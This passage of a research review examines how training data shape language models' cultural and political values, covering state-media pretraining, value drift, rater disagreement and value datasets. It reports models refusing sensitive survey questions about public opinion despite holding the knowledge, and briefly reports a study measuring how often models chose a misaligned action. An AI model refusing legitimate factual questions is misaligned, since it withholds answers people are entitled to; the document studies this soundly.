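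The timing of the good examples mattered surprisingly little. Without the extra instruction, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time when the examples were spread over the whole of pretraining, and 15.2% of the time when there were a tenth as many, all in the last 1% of training. A small laboratory could therefore train someone else's pretrained model further on such text for a fraction of the price of starting again. Scores on seven standard tests fell by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points.

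The experiment was limited to small models and English text, and each version was trained only once, so it is unknown how much two identical runs would have differed. The post-training was also lighter than what leading companies use. Still, with otherwise closely matched training, a drop from 45% to 9% is hard to attribute to chance, and it is good evidence that pretraining text can change how a model behaves.

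That finding is about dispositions and may not carry over to cultural values. The invented documents describe what an AI does, and the model is told during the test that it is an AI, so it only has to apply those descriptions to itself. A Danish novel or an Egyptian newspaper describes what people think, and a model can learn from the newspaper that many Egyptians disapprove of something without expressing disapproval when it answers as an assistant. Pretraining on a community's texts might therefore teach a model about that community's values without changing its default answers.

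### Text from a controlled press

Experiments with human political opinions go back at least to 2023, when Feng, Park and colleagues studied training on partisan corpora in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. Ceron and colleagues count it among several studies that slightly shifted a model's political leaning.

In a newer experiment, reported in *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model previously trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on Chinese news articles that the government had scripted, another on unscripted Chinese articles from state-controlled media with the same topics and dates, and a third on general Chinese web pages. All three then went through the same English post-training and answered 144 questions about China's leaders,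 institutions and political system.

After training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, the model almost 80% of the time gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Unscripted news had a smaller effect, and general web pages had the smallest. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages said yes, while the model trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

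All three versions were trained on Chinese text, so the differences between them must come from what the texts contained. The experiment is therefore the best evidence here that pretraining text can change the political views a model expresses. The 80% figure is how often an answer was more favourable, however slightly, not how much more favourable it was. Waight and colleagues replicated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but if a model had been trained on much more Chinese than either of these models, its answers might still change less.

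Commercial models have probably been trained on such articles too. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, and found that 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with state-coordinated media, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the material. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human judges who did not know which was which found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time.

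The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries that each have at least 70% of their language's speakers, and asked commercial models about each country's politics in that language and in English. The less free the press, the more the local-language answers favoured those in power. Good Authority, a political science website, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

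These comparisons are also correlational. As *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out, a model's region of origin influences its training data, the languages it supports and the rules for moderating its answers, and outsiders cannot easily separate these factors. Comparing one model's answers in two languages avoids some of this difficulty, but a company may moderate answers differently in each language. The Llama experiment makes training data a likely cause, but it does not show how much of the commercial models' behaviour the data explains.

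These results complicate the case for training on more languages. A corpus in a country's language contains the views of whoever publishes most in it, and in a country without a free press that may well be the government. State media are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access and some are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training data. A developer who collected more text in such a language could produce a model that reflects the government's views better than the public's.

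### Do more languages bring more values?

The language of a question can therefore make a large difference to a model's answers about a particular country's politics. It seems to matter less for broader values. In the comparison of American and Chinese models on Kialo statements, switching languages usually made no significant difference. One explanation is that Chinese and English texts differ far more about the Communist Party than about topics such as unpaid internships.

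A model that reads a language well might also have picked up the values of its speakers. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese in *Multilingual != Multicultural*. In earlier work, such as *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* by AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024), models answered a survey as a person with a given background. Real users rarely describe themselves this way, so Rystrøm and colleagues made the prompt's language the only cue to the user's background. They asked a model, in Danish for example, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down their answers. They then calculated the share in favour and compared the shares across topics with those in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

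Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills matched speakers' values more closely in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Among three OpenAI models, this held only in English. The relationship was not significant in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the models with better skills matched speakers' values less closely. Even the best match between any model and a population was a correlation of about 0.4.

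Neither pattern is strong evidence. Each family had only three models, and the larger Gemma models are better at most things, including following an unusual instruction about imaginary surveys, so their closer match may not come from knowing the language. The best predictor of a close match was consistency, meaning how similar a model's answers were when it was asked about the same topic again. This makes sense, because a model that answers erratically can't match any population well.

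The study included Danish and Dutch to test where a model's values come from, since each language is spoken mainly in one country. If pretraining texts determine those values, a model's answers in Danish should resemble those of Danes. They should resemble those of Americans if the values come from post-training, because developers do most of it in English. Five of the six models gave answers closer to American values than to local ones in Dutch, and three did in Danish, but none did in Portuguese. It is hard to tell whose values a model has matched, however, because most pairs of countries in the study have similar values, with correlations of 0.7 to 0.95.

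Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that better language skills don't automatically bring cultural alignment, and their results support that. But they compared finished models and did not vary the pretraining texts, so their study doesn't show what would happen if a developer added a lot of text by Danes. AceGPT-7B, the model for Arabic speakers, doesn't show the effect of adding text either, because its answers were too unreliable.

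### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would have to separate the language of a text from the culture of the person who wrote it. Translation makes this possible. Take Japanese, whose speakers nearly all live in one country, and train four models that are identical except for a small part of their pretraining text:

| | Texts by Japanese authors | Texts by American authors |
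|---|---|---|
| **In Japanese** | Originals | Translations |
| **In English** | Translations | Originals |

The researchers would give every model the same post-training and test it before and after, in both languages, with many wordings of each survey question. They would train each version several times to learn how much models differ by chance. They would also need to try more than one amount of the added text. Ideally they would repeat the experiment with a second country.

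Waight and colleagues considered it too expensive to train many models from scratch on different mixtures. That is true of large models, but a run with the small model in the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, or $40,000 at $2 an hour. Four versions with three runs each would cost about $480,000. The total would fall to about $80,000 if all 12 runs shared one pretrained model and differed only in the last tenth of training, where Tice and colleagues found that added text still works well. However, the study would miss any chance differences that arise earlier in training, and a small model might respond differently from a frontier one.

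If the models trained on Japanese authors moved towards Japanese survey answers whichever language the texts were in, then the content of the texts would shape values, and a community could influence a model through translations of its writing. If the American texts in Japanese translation had the same effect as the Japanese originals, the language itself would be responsible, and machine-translated web pages would work as well as a country's own literature. If the models could predict Japanese opinion accurately but their own answers did not change, pretraining would have given them knowledge that later training would still have to turn into values. If the four models differed after pretraining but not after post-training, communities would do better to spend their money on post-training.

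## How does later training change a model's values?

After pretraining a model on text from a hundred countries, a developer still has to turn it into an assistant through post-training. This stage uses a small part of the computation, but it could override much of what the model learned earlier because it teaches the model how to answer people.

Researchers can track how a model's values change by saving copies of it at many points during post-training and asking each copy the same questions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues did this in *Value Drifts* (2025) with four pretrained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family.

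### Measuring how opinions move

The questions came from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues kept 550 that call for a judgment, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. A question about whether to stop immigration qualified, unlike one about the current immigration rate.

Each copy of a model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, was neutral about it or opposed it. If these probabilities average 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 over all the answers on immigration, those three numbers count as the model's value on immigration. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgments and agreed with 92% of them.

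The study uses two measures of change. Drift magnitude is the probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its probability at the start. Drift time is the share of training steps that pass before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest point. If the probability of a neutral stance rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and gets there after 100 of 1,000 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.3 and the drift time is 0.1.

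### Fine-tuning moves opinions early

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 examples written by people. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was created to teach values.

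Training on either WildChat or Alpaca changed the models' opinions. WildChat raised the neutral share of the smallest Llama model's answers on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 but raised support for immigration by 0.15. The Qwen models' answers shifted in the same directions. These changes are consistent with the training data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

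Neutral responses of this kind aren't necessarily pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model would give balanced answers, but in a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, only 38% were balanced answers and 62% were refusals. The supportive answers are also hard to interpret as a political outlook, because Alpaca's examples tend to support whatever the topic is. Bhatia and colleagues connect this tendency with the general agreeableness of machine-written training data.

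The source of the answers is the most important detail for pluralism. Models pretrained by an American company and a Chinese company both became more neutral after training on conversations with a third company's chatbot. Olmo 3 and Apertus also learned partly from other developers' models, so this kind of training isn't unique to the experiment.

### Why preference training sometimes changes little

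After fine-tuning, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on pairs of answers, using three methods:

- **PPO** first trains a reward model on the pairs. It then rewards the language model for answers that score well, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point.
- **DPO** works on the pairs directly. If *p* is the probability that the model now gives to an answer and *p*₀ the probability it gave before this stage, DPO increases log(*p*/*p*₀) for the better answer relative to log(*p*/*p*₀) for the worse one.
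- **SimPO** leaves out the comparison with the starting model. Its training signal fades once the better answer is ahead by a set margin.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that training on standard preference data causes little or no drift in a model's values. They attribute this to a small "value gap" in two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, where the better and worse answers usually take a similar stance. If both answers avoid taking sides on abortion but one is clearer, training on the pair teaches the model to be clearer without changing its stance.

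The paper tests the explanation using pairs of answers with a large value gap. For 9,453 prompts, a Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the data marked the supportive answer as better, and the other marked the opposing answer as better. The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive stance, and its value-gap figures come from the version that favours supportive answers. Those figures are for the smallest Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat. The paper doesn't name the model behind the UltraFeedback figures, but the accompanying charts are for that same Llama model.

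| Method and data | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, UltraFeedback | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| PPO, value-gap pairs | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| DPO, value-gap pairs | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| SimPO, UltraFeedback | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| SimPO, value-gap pairs | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

"Little or no drift" describes some of these figures poorly. With ordinary data, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and support for immigration by 0.18. Both increases are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that Alpaca caused, which Bhatia and colleagues present as evidence that fine-tuning sets a model's values.

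The value-gap explanation fits the DPO results very well, but not the PPO results, where ordinary data moved support more on all three topics. With SimPO, the gap had a clear effect only on abortion. This may be partly because UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, which gives a model more time to move. The comparison between methods is also uneven because DPO's learning rate (the size of each adjustment) was 20 times that of the other two.

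DPO's results still show that a small dataset can greatly change a model's stance. Bhatia and colleagues found that a mostly neutral model's support for abortion rose by 0.84 when the supportive answer in each pair was labeled as better, and its opposition rose by 0.90 when they swapped the labels. The prompts and answers were the same in both cases, so the labels alone determined which side the model came to advocate.

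Other results in the paper call for caution. Bhatia and colleagues say that PPO largely preserves the values learned in fine-tuning, but PPO after fine-tuning on Alpaca raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54. The tables give identical magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models in this condition, so at least one set is probably a copying error. On the topic of racism, DPO raised the model's support by 0.18 even though the training marked opposing answers as better. GPT-4o may have had trouble interpreting "support" for that topic.

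The safest conclusion is that supervised fine-tuning changes a model's opinions quickly, and that preference training can change them again if the data and settings allow. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and others that reports a similar pattern for safety behaviour in Google's Gemini, where supervised fine-tuning also causes most of the change.

### How much culture the later data contain

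Post-training data can also lean differently from pretraining data, as Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples did on the political scale, and it may contain less about how people in different places live. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) examined this second difference in *The Culture Funnel*, a study from Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. They had a language model tag 5.6 million texts and prompts for cultural content, such as customs, food, moral attitudes and stereotypes. A question about a suitable wedding present in Egypt counts as cultural, while a request for information about Mount Everest does not.

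| Dataset | Training stage | Cultural, all topics | Cultural, humanities and arts | Share of mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% | 88% | under 0.1% |
| Dolci Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 12% | 49% | 42% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference optimisation | 18% | 36% | 4% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 0.8% | 26% | 89% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline from one stage to the next, but the overall share of cultural content rises from 12% in the fine-tuning set, Dolci, to 18% in the preference set, UltraFeedback. Differences in the amount of mathematics account for most of this rise. If Dolci had the same mix of topics as UltraFeedback, about 19.6% of it would be cultural. The decline between these two stages therefore occurs only within some topics, and is small once the topic mix is matched.

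The much larger drop after pretraining partly reflects how the researchers counted. They took 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and 10,000 from each of the other languages, so the 65% comes from a nearly even sample of languages rather than the mix a model would read if it trained on the whole corpus. They also tagged entire documents from CulturaX but only the prompts in the post-training sets. A long web page is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request is, and a request for a short story counts as non-cultural even if the answer is set at a Korean funeral.

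People also disagree about what counts as cultural. Three native speakers of each of seven languages labelled a sample of prompts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. The tagging model's agreement with the majority ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. With labels this uncertain, a difference between 12% and 18% means little, but disagreement over borderline cases can't explain a fall from 65% to 0.8%.

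Less cultural text in the later stages of training doesn't necessarily erase what a model learned earlier, since text about algebra, for example, doesn't contradict what it learned about Egyptian weddings. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much cultural knowledge post-training overwrites, so their counts are stronger evidence of a missed opportunity to teach culture than of lost knowledge. Later training data can also contain more cultural text. Volunteers from many countries wrote the prompts in the Aya Dataset, another fine-tuning set, and 68% of those prompts are cultural.

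### Training with cultural tags

Sahu and colleagues also tested whether their tags could help a model use the cultural material it has. They fine-tuned a model of 3.35 billion parameters on about 3.1 million examples in 67 languages, once without tags and once with tags for culture, place, topic, task and language between the prompt and the answer. They removed many tags at random so that the model would also learn to work without them.

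The tags raised accuracy from 65.4% to 73.4% on NormAd, a test of judging whether someone's behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a given country, and from 41.3% to 47.3% on BBQ, which tests for stereotypes. Accuracy fell by 1 point on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, and didn't change in mathematics.

The tags improved accuracy on NormAd only when the model answered directly, without reasoning step by step first. The gain was 8 points in several languages and 2.8 points in English. When the model reasoned first, the tags lowered accuracy by 3.9 points in several languages and 3.7 in English. Each figure comes from a single run. The model saw all five kinds of tags together, so the experiment can't show that the cultural ones caused the gains.

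Selecting only the cultural examples worked worse. When Sahu and colleagues further trained a finished assistant on the 15% of examples tagged as cultural, its NormAd score rose by 0.2 points and its mathematics score fell by 5. They suspect that examples people write specifically about culture would work better than examples filtered from a general collection.

### Knowledge that a model won't state

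A model can contain information about what people in a country think and still decline to provide it. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) call this the "alignment veto" in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They gave 26 models 864 survey questions for 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Some prompts asked the model to imagine being from a country, and others asked how an average person there would answer. Twenty-nine of the questions covered subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

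Models that had gone through full post-training refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose at each stage, from 9.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 18.6% after preference optimisation and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose slightly and then stayed level, so later training seems to have added refusals without damaging the model's knowledge.

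To measure accuracy, Zahraei and colleagues compared a model's answer *m* with the average human answer *h* in the same country:

accuracy = 1 − |*m* − *h*| / (highest option − lowest option).

If people average 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2.8, its accuracy is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. The same measure can apply to a refusal, because a language model gives every possible next token a probability even when it goes on to decline. The researchers took the probabilities of the permitted answers at the start of each refusal and calculated the answer they implied.

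These unstated answers had an average accuracy of 0.718 on sensitive questions, while the answers that models gave freely averaged 0.690. The pattern held for 19 of the 23 models with safety or preference training. These results are good evidence that refusing models can often estimate public opinion reasonably well, but weaker evidence that they withhold their better answers, because the gap is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale and the two averages cover different questions. Models refused most often on homosexuality, and opinion on that subject is easier to predict if it is more one-sided than on others. When Zahraei and colleagues widened the sensitive group to 222 questions, the gap in average accuracy disappeared.

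Refusal explains only part of the problem. Of the 29 sensitive questions, 11 fit the pattern of suppressed knowledge. On another nine, mostly about gender equality, models answered readily but got public opinion wrong. Zahraei and colleagues expect that only training data from the region would help with these. Models did reasonably well on the remaining nine.

Olmo's refusals rose, whereas preference training on UltraFeedback made Llama's answers less neutral. These results point in opposite directions because GPT-4o would have classified most refusals as neutral. The most likely explanation is that the developers' data rewarded different things. Preference training does not inherently make a model refuse more, and GPT-5 refused sensitive questions barely more often than harmless ones while answering the sensitive ones most accurately. Building a model for a region does not prevent excess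 refusals either. ALLaM-7B, an Arabic-focused model, had the largest excess, refusing sensitive questions 37.6 percentage points more often than harmless ones.

Whether a refusal is a fault depends on the request. If a journalist asks what most Jordanians think about homosexuality, a refusal leaves a factual question unanswered. But a model that gave the majority's view as its own advice to a gay teenager in Amman could harm the teenager, even if it represented the population accurately. Zahraei and colleagues take no position on which values a model should express, but they object that developers now make this choice without consulting the people concerned.

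### The same data can help one model and harm another

In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) give communities that want better post-training data reasons to be cautious about copying a selection that worked elsewhere. They measured features of Arabic, Japanese and Chinese fine-tuning datasets, including range of vocabulary, amount of repetition and how similar the examples were in meaning. They then used principal component analysis to reduce these features to three scales for each language.

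They then chose examples from the high or low end of a scale, fine-tuned three models on them and compared the results with those from a random selection of the same size. Most of the Arabic and Japanese selections had about 2,000 examples. The tests covered cultural knowledge, values and norms. The scores below are fractions of the range observed on each test.

Training on one selection of examples from CIDAR, an Arabic instruction dataset, lowered Llama's average score by 0.112 and raised a DeepSeek model's by 0.117. Because the examples were the same, the difference must come from the models or from chance. Chance probably accounts for some of it, because these were the largest loss and the largest gain among 30 selections tried on each model.

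The wider results are also mixed. On the Arabic scale that Masoud and colleagues consider most reliable, examples from the high end beat random ones in 9 of 15 comparisons, and examples from the low end did so in 8. If both ends help about equally often, a developer can't use the scale to decide which examples to prefer. The study covered only 9 to 13 datasets per language and gives little support to any general rule for choosing training data.

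### If only the pretraining data are diverse

Suppose a group of universities pretrains a model on a balanced collection of text from a hundred countries, then saves money by fine-tuning it on WildChat. The model would probably contain more information about those countries than its competitors. But it might soon give the same noncommittal answers as GPT-3.5 to questions about immigration, and its users would see little of the diversity in its pretraining data.

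Pretraining would still affect a model's values after later training. In the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment, most of the difference between two models remained after identical post-training, and the Llama models trained on Chinese state news were still more favourable to the government after their own post-training. Neither experiment varied the texts in both stages, so they don't show how much of a deliberately diverse outlook would survive the fine-tuning that public projects use. They suggest that only part of it would survive, and that the amount would depend on how strongly the later data push the model towards a different outlook.

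The universities would therefore need to diversify the example answers too, check whether their preference pairs differ in values or only in style, and decide which sensitive questions the model should answer. They would have to test the results on their own model, since another team's gains may not carry over. The computation costs little compared with pretraining. The larger expense is paying people in many countries to write and judge the answers. Most developers avoid this expense by using answers from someone else's model.

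## How can a model be trained for many languages and value sets?

A developer that has paid for text and answers from many countries still has to combine them in one model. Giving one language a larger share of the training leaves less for the others, and raters who disagree give the model conflicting feedback. If the developer pools everything, the largest groups usually have the most influence on the model.

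### Why small languages lose out

A low-resource language has little digital text available for training, though many people may speak it. Communications of the ACM's *Aligning AI with Culture* reports that Indian languages typically make up about 0.01% of the training data of large mainstream models.

Speakers of such languages also pay more for every sentence, because the tokeniser splits their text into more tokens. Developers build this program before pretraining. The usual method starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample. Common English words become single tokens. A Hindi letter takes three bytes and an English letter takes one, so Hindi words need more merges. If the sample contains little Hindi, the tokeniser learns few of those merges and breaks Hindi words into many tokens.

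Suppose a sentence takes 15 tokens in English and 45 in another language. A user who pays by the token pays three times as much, and only a third as much text fits into the model's context window. Training suffers too, because a billion tokens contain only a third as many sentences. A developer can reduce the problem by building the tokeniser from a sample with a better balance of languages, but must do so before pretraining. A community that adapts someone else's open-weight model usually inherits the tokeniser along with the parameters.

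Languages also share a model's limited parameters. Training on one language helps a model with related ones, since much of what it learns from Spanish is useful for Portuguese. But a model of fixed size has less room for each language as the number grows, and at some point adding another makes it worse at the rest. Larger models can hold more languages, so this limit affects small public projects most.

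### Choosing how often a model sees each language

Developers can compensate for scarce text by sampling it more often. If *n* is the amount of text in a language, a common rule makes its share of training proportional to

*n*^α,

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 each language keeps its natural share, and at α = 0 all languages get equal shares. The table applies the rule to a corpus with 99% of its text in one language and 1% in another, assuming that the training run is as long as the corpus.

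| α | Small language's share of training | Times the model sees its text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 4 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20 |
| 0 | 50% | 50 |

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on fresh text, but that the value of further repetition eventually fell to zero. By that standard, α = 0.7 is fairly safe and α = 0.3 wastes much of the small language's share. The comparison is rough because the paper repeated a model's whole training set, while here most of the text stays fresh.

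With many languages, the main drawback is that the model sees much less of the largest one. Suppose English has half the text and 50 other languages have 1% each. At α = 0.3, each small language rises only from 1% to 1.9%, so repetition is hardly a concern, but English falls from 50% to 6%. The model would read about an eighth as much English, the language of a large part of the world's scientific and technical writing. Changing α can raise the small languages' share only by lowering that of English.

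### Translated and machine-written text

Instead of repeating text, a developer can collect more of it. Param 1, an Indian model with 2.9 billion parameters, took 25% of its training data from Indian languages, according to Communications of the ACM. If those languages started at a share of 0.01%, a developer would have to show the model each text 2,500 times to reach 25% by repetition, so a project like this needs a different collection of text.

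Machine translation can produce large amounts of text cheaply. A model can learn vocabulary, grammar and facts from this text, but the content is still what English speakers chose to write about. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) tested six models made for Indian languages against nationally representative surveys and questions about local practices. These models matched Indian values and practices no better than global models did, and sometimes worse. The paper attributes this to the Western bias of web-scale pretraining, which small or translated local datasets could not overcome, and recommends using untranslated regional text. The explanation is plausible, but comparing finished models can't show how much of the failure is due to translation.

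*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites evidence from 194 languages that multilingual training data widens the geographic range of a model's cultural knowledge but does not represent places evenly.

Models can also write new training text. But a model writes best in the languages, and about the cultures, that it already knows well, so synthetic text is least reliable where developers need it most, unless they base it on information from outside the model.

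### What happens when raters disagree

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to a moral question and 40% prefer answer B. A system trained to give the more popular answer will always give A, while a distributional model will give A 60% of the time and B 40%.

In practice, the result depends on how hard the developer pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. With a penalty of weight β for moving away from a starting model that gives A and B equally often, the trained model's odds of giving A are

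(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β).

At β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model gives answer A 60% of the time, which preserves the split in the ratings. With the same ratings, lowering β to 0.1 raises the odds to about 58 to 1, and the minority's answer appears less than 2% of the time.

If 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, a model that always gives A satisfies 60% of users. A distributional model, which gives each answer as often as users prefer it, satisfies 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because the majority loses more in total than the minority gains. Only a steerable model that knows what each user wants could satisfy everyone. This is a strong argument for steering when people want different things for themselves, but a weaker one when they disagree about what people owe to others.

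#### Preference learning as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. With more than two answers, this ranking can differ from the majority's preference. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

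Suppose 100 raters compare three answers, A, B and C. Sixty prefer A to B and B to C, while the other forty prefer B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would win. A developer can therefore change the result by adding an answer, such as C, that nobody ranks first.

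The rule also gives raters who understand the system a reason to misreport their views, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to someone. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth 10 points to each low-income student and −1 point to everyone else. If 20% of users have low incomes, mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. The researchers prove that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons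 alone, however many it has.

One proposed method estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data, such as the rater's income, affects the ratings. The method was tested on chatbot data that mixed ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness. In one version, the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for the helpfulness ratings alone and 77% for the harmlessness ratings alone. The method can detect a conflict without identifying its cause, but the developer still has to decide whose preference should count.

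### Who rates the answers

If pooling favours the majority of raters, the choice of raters matters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models in late 2023. The participants described their background and values. They then held 8,011 conversations, many on subjects they considered controversial, and rated the models' answers from 1 to 100.

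The models are now obsolete, but the dataset was the first to link such ratings to detailed profiles of the raters. Model rankings varied by group. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 placed four positions lower among participants in the United States, a small Llama model seven lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven higher in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

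Kirk and colleagues then simulated giving a small group the power to choose one model for everyone. When only men chose, women and non-binary people tended to get a model that they rated lower. In the American sample, a panel of 100 white people did slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative panel of the same size, but worse for people who weren't white. Higher average satisfaction can therefore hide a loss for a minority. Even the most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of the Americans who compared it with up to three others.

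PRISM's sample is itself skewed, since all participants spoke English and more than 40% came from the United States or Britain. But it shows that this kind of work can be cheap. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, which comes to about £16,000 for all 1,500, before platform fees and the researchers' time.

### Which answers they can choose from

A diverse group of raters can't express its preferences if every answer offered reflects the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, examined this problem in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers showed 15,000 people everyday requests with four answers each. One was a model's default answer, and the researchers selected the other three to represent opposite values and a balanced position. They scored people's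 choices on the two scales of the Inglehart-Welzel map, then scored 21 models' answers to the same requests.

In every country, people's scores were spread across the map. In English, the models stayed almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive quarter, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. They leaned less this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional answers.

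The 41% probably exaggerates the gap. Each person saw 20 of the 60 requests, and only about 14 of those concerned the two scales, so a position on one scale reflects roughly seven choices. With so few choices, people with identical values would end up at different positions by chance. The main analysis also left out every case in which someone preferred the model's default answer. Even so, chance can't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

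This matters for training because developers usually get candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times. In sets of four such answers, a traditional answer appeared only 15% of the time on average, and one that put security first appeared 30% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. The models evidently could express these values but didn't do so by default.

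The researchers then trained Llama models to favour one end of a scale, using requests from PRISM. Fine-tuning on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, had almost no effect. The *Value Drifts* experiments had the same problem when the better and worse answers took the same stance. With varied answers from a single model, the fine-tuned model expressed the desired values better than the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn these preferences, but not that people would like the outcome.

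The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 requests, at least ten people compared the responses, so a developer can see how opinions differ on a single request. In PRISM, each request had only one rater.

### Turning a survey into training data

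Five countries are still few, and recruiting raters in a hundred would be slow. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) instead uses existing interviews from the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries, totaling 156,658 people. The researchers kept the questions about what people ought to do and dropped those about personal habits or the state of the world. They then selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of age, sex and education.

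A language model receives one person's profile and that person's answers to a group of related questions. It then invents a realistic dilemma and two responses, one that fits the person's answers and one that takes a contrasting view. A second step expands both responses into the style of an assistant. This produces about 500,000 triplets, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. All are in English, to separate values from language.

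To test the data, Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each version answered 900 dilemmas from a different framework, GLOBE, which describes societies on nine dimensions such as assertiveness and acceptance of hierarchy. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers measured the average distance between those scores and the country's own.

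Training reduced this error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, relative to the untrained model. Telling the model only the user's country reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%. In a separate comparison for India with equal amounts of data, triplets based on the survey cut the error by 18.1%, compared with 7% for triplets based on invented personas. The real answers therefore added information about India that the model could not generate itself.

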